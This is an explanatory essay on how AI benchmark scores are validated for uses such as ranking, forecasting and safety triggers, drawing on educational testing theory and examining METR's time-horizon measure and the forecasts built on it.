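# AI benchmarks used beyond what they were validated for

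## What it takes to validate a test for a use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. MNIST, a famous early one, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, and a program's score is the percentage it names correctly. GSM8K works the same way with grade-school math word problems, and SWE-bench with faults in real software. The practice goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. It gave research teams the same data and well-defined problem, then measured their programs on data that no team had seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces how this aid to funding decisions became the field's main way of judging its models.

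People now use benchmark scores for more than comparing AI systems. Forecasters use them to predict when future systems will arrive, AI companies include them in their safety policies, and lawmakers have set legal thresholds using related measures, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Whether a score is suitable for such a use is a question of validity, the term in educational and psychological testing for the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of a score. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another.

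### One score, three uses

Suppose one language model solves 400 of the 500 tasks on a coding benchmark and a competitor solves 380. To rank the two, a researcher needs to know that both worked under the same conditions, with the same tools and number of attempts, and that the gap is larger than luck would produce. Suppose both models solve the same 350 tasks, the leader alone solves another 50, and the competitor alone solves another 30. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to solve any one of those 80 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would come up about one time in thirty. That is decent evidence that the leader is better at tasks of this kind, and the ranking doesn't require showing that the tasks resemble a programmer's job.

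A forecaster might draw a curve through each year's best score and use it to predict when AI will do a software engineer's work. For this use, the test's resemblance to the job matters a great deal. The forecaster needs a criterion, meaning the real-world outcome that a score should predict or stand for, and evidence that scores track it. The criterion might be hours of engineering work saved, or the share of a model's changes that a project's maintainers accept. The relation between scores and the criterion must also hold for systems stronger than any on which someone has checked it. The scale is a further problem because no score can exceed 100%. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. MNIST has long been saturated, with the best methods at about 99.87%, so the flat line at the top of its chart reflects the test's ceiling rather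 than the pace of progress in machine vision.

A company might instead promise extra safeguards once a model scores 85%, which makes that score a trigger for action. Suppose the company's testers set up their software badly, so that every model scores ten points below what it could. The ranking of the models would stay the same, but a model that scored 80% could have scored 90%, and the company would not have added the promised safeguards. Using a score as a trigger therefore requires evidence that the testers elicited the model's best performance, that the score is precise near 85%, and that the danger does begin around that score.

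Test designers in education have long taken differences between uses into account. In *Evaluating test validity* (2016), Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, describes how a designer would build a reading test differently for three uses. A test for placing pupils in classes has to be most precise at the cut-off score. A test for comparing countries has to be fair to each country's curriculum. A test for guiding a teacher's next lessons needs subscores reliable enough to show which skill a child lacks.

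The harm from contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data, also depends on the use. If contamination raises every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking may stay the same, but the forecaster's dates will be too early and models that have memorised answers will set off the company's trigger. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) considers contamination likely even where developers act in good faith, and cites evidence that models did markedly worse when researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K.

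### From criteria to constructs

The simplest way to validate a test is to correlate its scores with a criterion. For example, an employer gives applicants a block puzzle, waits a year, and checks whether the high scorers became better workers. The employer doesn't need to value skill with blocks or know why the puzzle works.

That method doesn't work when nobody can identify an adequate criterion. No single observable event amounts to anxiety or intelligence in a person, or to "reasoning" in a language model. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), building on the work of a committee of the American Psychological Association. They used the term "construct" for an ability or condition that a test should measure but that nobody can observe directly.

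Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to show what changes when a test is said to measure a construct. Scores on some test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a tester tells them they have failed an exam. A claim about palm sweating alone needs no further evidence. Once someone adds that X measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when told they have failed. Choosing between these explanations takes more findings. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and career goals are negligible, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. On their account,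 an interpretation of a test is supported when the test's scores fit that network, both where the theory predicts a correlation and where it predicts none.

Two remarks in the same paper apply directly to AI. The first, which Cronbach and Meehl took from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, concerns coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, the test is working as it should. If coaching improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of the pupil's ability. The same reasoning applies to a model whose developer trains it on benchmark-like tasks. Cronbach and Meehl's second remark is that anyone who rejects the test author's theory of the construct cannot rely on the author's validation and must validate the test again.

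By the 1950s psychologists had several kinds of validity on their books, and a test maker could pick whichever was convenient. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American test maker, set out to end this, first in a handbook chapter of 1989 and then in an article of 1995. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a single overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support both the reading of a score and the actions that people take on it. The judgement draws on six aspects:

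- content: whether the tasks cover the domain
- substantive: whether test takers really use the processes that the tasks should call on
- structural: whether the scoring matches the makeup of the ability
- generalizability: whether scores carry over to other tasks, settings and groups
- external: whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts
- consequential: what the testing brings about, intended or not

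Good evidence on one aspect of validity does not justify ignoring the others, though Messick allowed that a tester who cannot get one form of evidence may rely more on the rest.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are professional guidelines from three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement. The 2014 edition stays close to Messick, saying that "it is the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses that are evaluated" (quoted in Shepard). Under the *Standards*, anyone who interprets a score for a use that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation for that use, giving a rationale and, where necessary, collecting new evidence. So if the makers of a coding benchmark offered it as a way to compare models, a forecaster who uses it to make predictions is responsible for justifying that use. The *Standards* were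 written for tests of people and don't bind AI companies, but they remain the most developed statement of what a careful user of scores would do.

### From a score to a decision, step by step

Messick's single judgement gives a tester little help with where to start. Michael Kane, also of the Educational Testing Service, developed a procedure and published its fullest version in 2013. The tester first writes out the interpretation/use argument, which is the chain of inferences that leads from a score to a decision. The tester then asks what evidence supports each inference, and bolder claims need more evidence.

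The coding benchmark in the earlier example has 500 tasks, each requiring the model to repair a fault in an open-source program. The model scores 80%.

The chain begins with the observed score. A "solved" mark should mean that the model repaired the fault, but the scoring software records only that the repaired program passed a set of automatic checks. Lax checks accept wrong repairs, and checks that demand one particular form of repair reject other correct ones. The evidence for this step comes from programmers who read a sample of the results and count the wrong passes and wrong failures.

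The next step is to infer the expected score, the percentage that the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for this step: the test data are independent of the model (which contamination violates), the tasks are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. With 500 independent tasks and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. The company with its trigger at 85% could feel fairly safe, since the whole interval is below the trigger.

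But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 500 tasks come from only ten programs, 50 from each, and that results within a program have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1, which is 5.9. The score stays the same, but the interval widens to about 8.5 points either side, so it runs from 71.5% to 88.5% and now includes the trigger.

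The next step is to infer ability in the wider domain, software engineering, from success at repairing faults of this kind. Adding more tasks of the same sort does not support this inference, because software engineers also work out what vague requests mean, design systems and review each other's changes, and a benchmark of isolated repairs contains little of that. The relevant evidence is an analysis of what engineers do and how much of it the tasks sample, correlations between the score and other measures of engineering ability, studies of how the model reaches its answers, and, most importantly, the model's performance on real jobs.

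The last step is the decision based on the score. If the company leaves off its safeguards because the model scored below 85%, it assumes that models below that line cannot do serious harm, that the safeguards would reduce harm from models above it, and that 85% balances false alarms and misses sensibly. Most of the evidence for these assumptions is about what attackers can do with a capable model, how well the safeguards hold, and the consequences of delay, rather than about coding tests. Messick suggested comparing a proposed use with its alternatives, including ways of serving the same purpose without the test.

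Kane warned that evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that the links may not join at all. One study may show that a benchmark score predicts a model's performance on further benchmark tasks, while a firm shows separately that its engineers work well with a tool built on the model. Both studies can be sound even though the first supplies no premise for the second, because the first measures the model alone and the second measures engineers using the tool. Describing both as evidence of "coding ability" makes this difference easy to miss. Reynolds's real example is legal research, where vendors advertised tools as free of invented content because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found invented content on more than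 17% of queries. Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework already has room for assumptions about how the links join. Listing them separately is still useful in practice, because different organisations commonly produce the separate pieces of evidence in AI and none of them sees the whole chain.

### Whether consequences count

Scholars still disagree about whether Messick was right to include consequences in validity. The case against including them can be illustrated with a thermometer. If a school sends healthy children home because someone misunderstands what a normal temperature is, the thermometer is still accurate, and the school is at fault. James Popham, an American testing scholar, made this objection in the title of a 1997 article, *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, went further and defined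 validity without reference to use. Under their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the broad definition combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a use of it is justified.

Shepard objects that if scores vary with both intelligence and practice on similar questions, the definition from Borsboom and colleagues gives no obvious way to fault the test, though most people would want to. Borsboom and colleagues grant that a test can be valid in their sense and still be biased or predict poorly. Shepard thinks calling such a test valid would mislead the public, since testing experts spent decades teaching courts, parents and officials that a valid test is one fit for its purpose. *Griggs v. Duke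 Power Co.* (1971) supports her point. In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose workers for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black applicants, and the company had no evidence that the scores related to job performance. The court held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", so the ruling did not depend on whether the tests measured intelligence.

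Much of this dispute is about a word, judging by *The great validity debate* (2016) by Newton and Baird, who edited a collection in which the main camps answered one another. None of the contributors denied that someone must evaluate whether a use is appropriate, but they disagreed about whether to call the result validity. Cizek still regards the disagreement as substantive. Daniel Koretz, another contributor, doubted that decades of teaching the broad meaning had led officials to understand it. The dispute continued in 2022, when Cizek publicly debated two writers of the field's next handbook chapter on validity (Center for Assessment, *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice*, 2022).

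Messick held that harm from using a test counts against the validity of that use only when it stems from one of two defects in the measurement, a narrower claim than his critics often allow. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than what the test should measure affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam demands difficult reading, or too easy, as when some pupils already know a reading passage well. Messick considered harm that follows from an accurate measurement a problem of social policy.

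Contamination fits this scheme. It resembles a reading test whose passage the test-taker already knows, but on a larger scale. Suppose a model's score triggers the company's policy, and the company holds back a profitable model. If the model is as capable as its score suggests, the lost revenue is a cost of the policy, and people can argue about whether the policy is worth it. If the model had memorised the answers, the same loss is evidence against using the score for this purpose.

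In practice, the dispute determines what the word "validated" covers, and so who has to produce which evidence. Under the narrow definition, a benchmark's makers can call it a valid measure of coding ability, and the trigger is a separate policy that needs its own defence. Under the broad definition, nobody may call the score valid for the trigger until someone has studied the trigger. Both sides demand the same study, but the narrow definition makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else has done it. This matters because Newton and Baird report a contributor's observation that testers sometimes do no validation at all.

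Attaching stakes to a test changes what its scores depend on, because people respond to the stakes. The thermometer comparison fails here, since sending a child home does not change how mercury expands. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor, which is now known as Campbell's law. Goodhart's law, often paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure", comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities rely on it for control.

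This can happen to a benchmark without any dishonesty. Researchers try many methods and keep those that raise the score, so they end up with methods that suit the test. Bean and colleagues liken the effect to contamination. The benchmark then fails even Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, because variations in ability no longer account for the variations in scores. People who exclude consequences from validity still have to watch them, if only to know what the score currently measures.

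### How AI benchmarks measure up

Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply this kind of evidence. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 by screening them with a language model. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made about it.

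Of the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence or argument that the benchmark measures what it should. Most (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but researchers contest nearly half of those definitions. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Another 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, which undermines any inference from the items to a wider population. Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, although benchmarks are meant for comparison. About a third compared model scores with a human baseline, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.

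These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The reviewers recorded what papers reported, so a benchmark could be better than its paper. The full sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But the standard was lenient, since a paper could pass the validity question by remarking that its tasks came from real code. In Kane's terms, most of the questions concern the steps up to ability in the wider domain, and almost none concern the decision.

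A paper can argue well for its benchmark and still be wrong, so the scores are better evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They applied two checks that psychologists have used since 1959. Two tests of the same construct should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree more than tests of different constructs do (discriminant validity).

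First they removed eight of the 56 benchmarks because their rankings meant little. They counted four as saturated because the gap between the best and the median model was under 5% of the possible score range, although a gap that small could also arise well below the ceiling. The rankings on the other four seemed to depend on whether a model put its answer in the expected format. Among the remaining 48, the safety benchmarks often failed the convergent check. Correlations between model rankings on benchmarks that share the label of bias, refusal, or detection of unsafe content varied widely and were frequently near zero or negative.

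The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, agreeing with each other whatever their labels. A reasoning benchmark's ranking of models was about as similar to a knowledge benchmark's ranking as to another reasoning benchmark's. The researchers confirmed this on individual questions by predicting each model's answers from either a single ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities raised their measure of predictive accuracy by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, no more than the 0.016 gain for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was larger, at 0.062, for refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which the benchmarks' designers intended to be separate.

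The correlations between the benchmarks partly reflected how they were scored. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or another language model as judge) had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared concept. This is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense.

For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ's accuracy score tracked rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies that publish a bias result with a new model often publish only the BBQ result, so when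 the score rises, readers may mistake an improvement in reasoning for a decline in bias.

The findings have a more charitable reading. Strong models tend to be strong at everything, and the analysis does not remove that general factor, so two distinct abilities could rise together and look like one. "Bias" may also cover several separate things that have no reason to correlate. None of this matters much for ranking, because any capability benchmark will do if they all put models in the same order. It matters a great deal for a trigger, which concerns a particular ability at a particular level, because knowing that one model is generally better than another does not show whether it has reached that level.

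A measure can reasonably be put to a new use if new evidence supports that use. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because its readings agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Later, as Cronbach and Meehl recount, observers found that they agreed with each other more when they used it, that samples of a material melted at nearly the same reading, and that a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. This evidence justified using the thermometer to check judgments made by touch, even though touch had been the original reason to trust it. Duke Power also put a test to a new use, deciding who would get the better positions, but gathered no evidence that the test could do this. This is an example of drift, in which people change what they use a score for without new evidence to support the new use.

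## METR's time horizon as an input to AI forecasts

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025 it published a measure of this ability called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, at which METR estimates the system succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates shows the horizon doubling every few months, and people soon used it to argue about jobs, investment and when AI will do research without human help. METR has collected evidence on how far its measure applies beyond the original tasks, but many uses of the chart go further than that evidence supports.

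### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest are single steps of a developer's work and take a person at most 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. In one task of about an hour, the test-taker sees examples of data in two formats, works out the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a program that does it. In an eight-hour task, the test-taker has to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

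The researchers measured how long the tasks take by timing skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4)) rather than the arithmetic mean of 2.5. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

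Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and automatic scoring marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Successes become rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of b, so h is the 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of five hours and b = 1 would succeed on 83% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at 20-hour tasks.

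The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which (t/h)^b equals 1/4. With h = 5 hours, it is 1.25 hours if b = 1 and about 0.7 hours if b = 0.7. Two systems with the same published 50% horizon can therefore differ almost twofold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

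A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in each group could plan around them, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

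METR plotted the logarithm of each system's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What METR claimed and what readers took from it

The paper's main claim concerns the growth of AI ability on software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues also forecast that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, which they set at 167 hours, around mid-2029. The 80% interval around that date was only about two years wide, but it left out possible changes in the trend and possible differences between the test and real work, both of which the researchers considered larger sources of uncertainty.

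METR's researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the test-taker works. Systems did worse on the messier tasks, but their rate of improvement was similar to that on the less messy ones. The researchers also gave systems some real jobs from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on these jobs than the people who maintained the software, and the systems performed as the contractors' times predicted. So "human working time" is closer to a capable newcomer's time than to an experienced employee's.

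Readers drew broader conclusions from METR's chart. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told listeners that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. *The scariest chart in AI*, a newsletter article by Natural 20, described a horizon of 14.5 hours as nearly two days of expert labour replaced in a single session. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* found that people who post the chart often imply or state that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's figures for 2026, used the current pace to support a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow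 AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, responded to such readings in a January 2026 note for METR. A horizon of five hours means that a system has even odds of completing tasks like those in the test that take people five hours. It doesn't mean that the system works unattended for five hours, since systems usually finish much faster than people do. Kwa also asked readers to take the error bars seriously. METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

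Replacing workers and reaching AGI both depend on abilities that the test barely samples. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the systems' perception was poor. All the tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last months involve other people. Kwa asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works alone. METR had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so the question had no right answer. In terms of Kane's interpretation/use argument, readers had inferred ability at whole jobs from ability on a sample of software tasks, without evidence for that inference.

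### How a horizon becomes a date

To get a date from the chart, a forecaster needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time. A 167-hour working month is about 33 times Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, a gap of about five doublings. Those take 35 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 18 months at 3.6 months each, the pace in METR's latest update. Counting from December 2025, when METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart, the slower pace gives November 2028 and the faster one June 2027.

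The starting point matters about as much. A one-month horizon is 6.5 doublings away if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, and three doublings away if it was at the top. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the two forecasts are about two years apart.

A forecaster can also get a later date by asking for something slightly different. The table below uses the gaps METR measured and assumes the horizon doubles equally fast in each case. METR did find similar exponential trends in other domains, though from different starting points.

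| What the forecast requires | Horizon shorter by | Extra doublings | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4 to 6 times | 2.0 to 2.6 | 14 to 18 months | 7 to 9 months |
| A month of work by someone who already knows the software | 5 to 18 times | 2.3 to 4.2 | 16 to 29 months | 8 to 15 months |
| Work done by looking at a screen | 40 to 100 times | 5.3 to 6.6 | 37 to 47 months | 19 to 24 months |

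Some work needs far more than 80% reliability. With a five-hour horizon and b = 1, the fitted curve puts the 98% horizon at about six minutes, but nobody has the data to check such a figure. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

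The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used the chart in a more elaborate model of when AI will automate AI research. The group has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer). One milestone in its model is the "automated coder", an AI system that could take over the programming at an AI company. Kwa pointed out that changing a single parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

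The parameter describes whether successive doublings become easier or harder, and a simplified calculation shows why it has so much influence. Suppose the next doubling takes seven months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take 29 months instead of 35, and any number of doublings fits into 70 months, because 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 and so on never adds up to more than 70. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last instead, five take 43 months and ten take 112. Kwa saw a good argument that growth will eventually outpace an exponential, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. Forecasters can't tell from this argument when growth will start to depart from an exponential or how sharply, and METR has little data on either.

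Existing measurements can't settle the matter because the curves begin to separate only after several doublings. After 14 months, when steady growth has produced two doublings, the other two curves are still within 10% of the steady one. Kwa estimated the usual error on a single horizon at about a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between systems are more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every system's horizon, but Kwa still thought it made little sense to care about differences of 10% or 20%. METR showed that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This rules out some large departures from exponential growth, but not the small ones on which the AI Futures model depends.

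Forecasting automated research also requires converting time horizons into time saved. Kwa warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates, because an AI system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. Estimating the time saved would require data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results, which METR's chart doesn't include.

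### Reliable slopes, unreliable levels

METR's time horizon chart has proved more reliable as a measure of growth than as a measure of any one system. If METR's contractors were slow and every task really takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve, but their doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues designed the study with this in mind and were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single system's horizon.

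An independent check in November 2026 supported METR's estimate of the doubling time. METR treats the length of each task as known exactly, though it is often estimated from a few successful attempts or guessed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these lengths through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If the lengths were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check did not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR would underestimate how long those tasks take, and the doubling time could be wrong too. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham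 had earlier pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Forecasters who trusted the trend have also done reasonably well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. Anyone who had expected the trend to flatten would have been further off.

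Expecting a sharp jump also proved wrong in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. The newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, which was faster than the long-run rate of every 210 days but much too slow for such a jump. Both episodes suggest that the recent trend predicts horizons well over several months. They provide less support for forecasts that extend ten doublings ahead and cover kinds of work that nobody has tested.

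Some parts of the curve are based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that between two and four hours, the original suite may have had only six usable samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could raise its horizon without improving much at anything else. The critique doesn't establish that any company did this, but the longer tasks have the most influence on a leading system's horizon, and a handful of similar tasks is weak evidence about software work in general. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that all of METR's tasks can be scored automatically. Companies train their models most successfully on such tasks, through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a program rewards correct results. Ord still thought that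 such a clear trend across very different tasks suggested METR was measuring something real.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look the same on METR's chart. They did not dispute the exponential growth, but if equal distances on the chart represent unequal amounts of progress, a faster doubling time in one period is not by itself evidence that AI was improving faster.

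In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A thermometer does, because one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on its scale. Without equal units, Lewis argues, nobody can use a measure of capability to show that capability is growing exponentially or slowing down. This objection counts against the claim that AI becomes "twice as good every seven months". It has less force against a narrow forecast about which software tasks AI will complete next year, because that forecast doesn't need a scale of general capability.

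### Running out of hard tasks

Most tasks in METR's original suite took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. A system's horizon is the task length at which its success curve falls to 50%. Once a system completes most of the longest tasks, that length is near or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends mainly on the curve shape METR assumed. The test is then close to saturation, although the chart has no ceiling like the 100% line on an ordinary benchmark.

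In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks these were too few to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. In February Natural 20 reported the first published figure for the model, 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching up to 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and two days later Cotra gave the horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

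METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the level to which Cotra had given a one-in-five chance for the end of the year. Comparing the new horizons with the old ones is a problem of linking two scales, because it assumes that an hour means the same on both sets of tasks.

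The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Two tasks are a small sample, but they matter for forecasts of automated research because researchers spend part of their time deciding what is worth testing, and no program can check that decision. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are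 easy to check.

Evidence from real workplaces is the closest thing to a criterion for the time horizon, and it has begun to appear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because real work requires more background knowledge than METR's tasks and has no automatic scoring. METR had already reported lower success under both conditions, including in its study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written code. Naam also used horizons projected from other benchmarks, not ones METR had measured. A constant gap of 33 times would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam found that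 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. Four months of data from one company are too few to show whether this will continue, but if it does, the delay will keep getting longer and the growth rate METR measured, the best-supported part of its work, will not carry over to real jobs.

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more direct test by giving six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the group estimates from many benchmarks.

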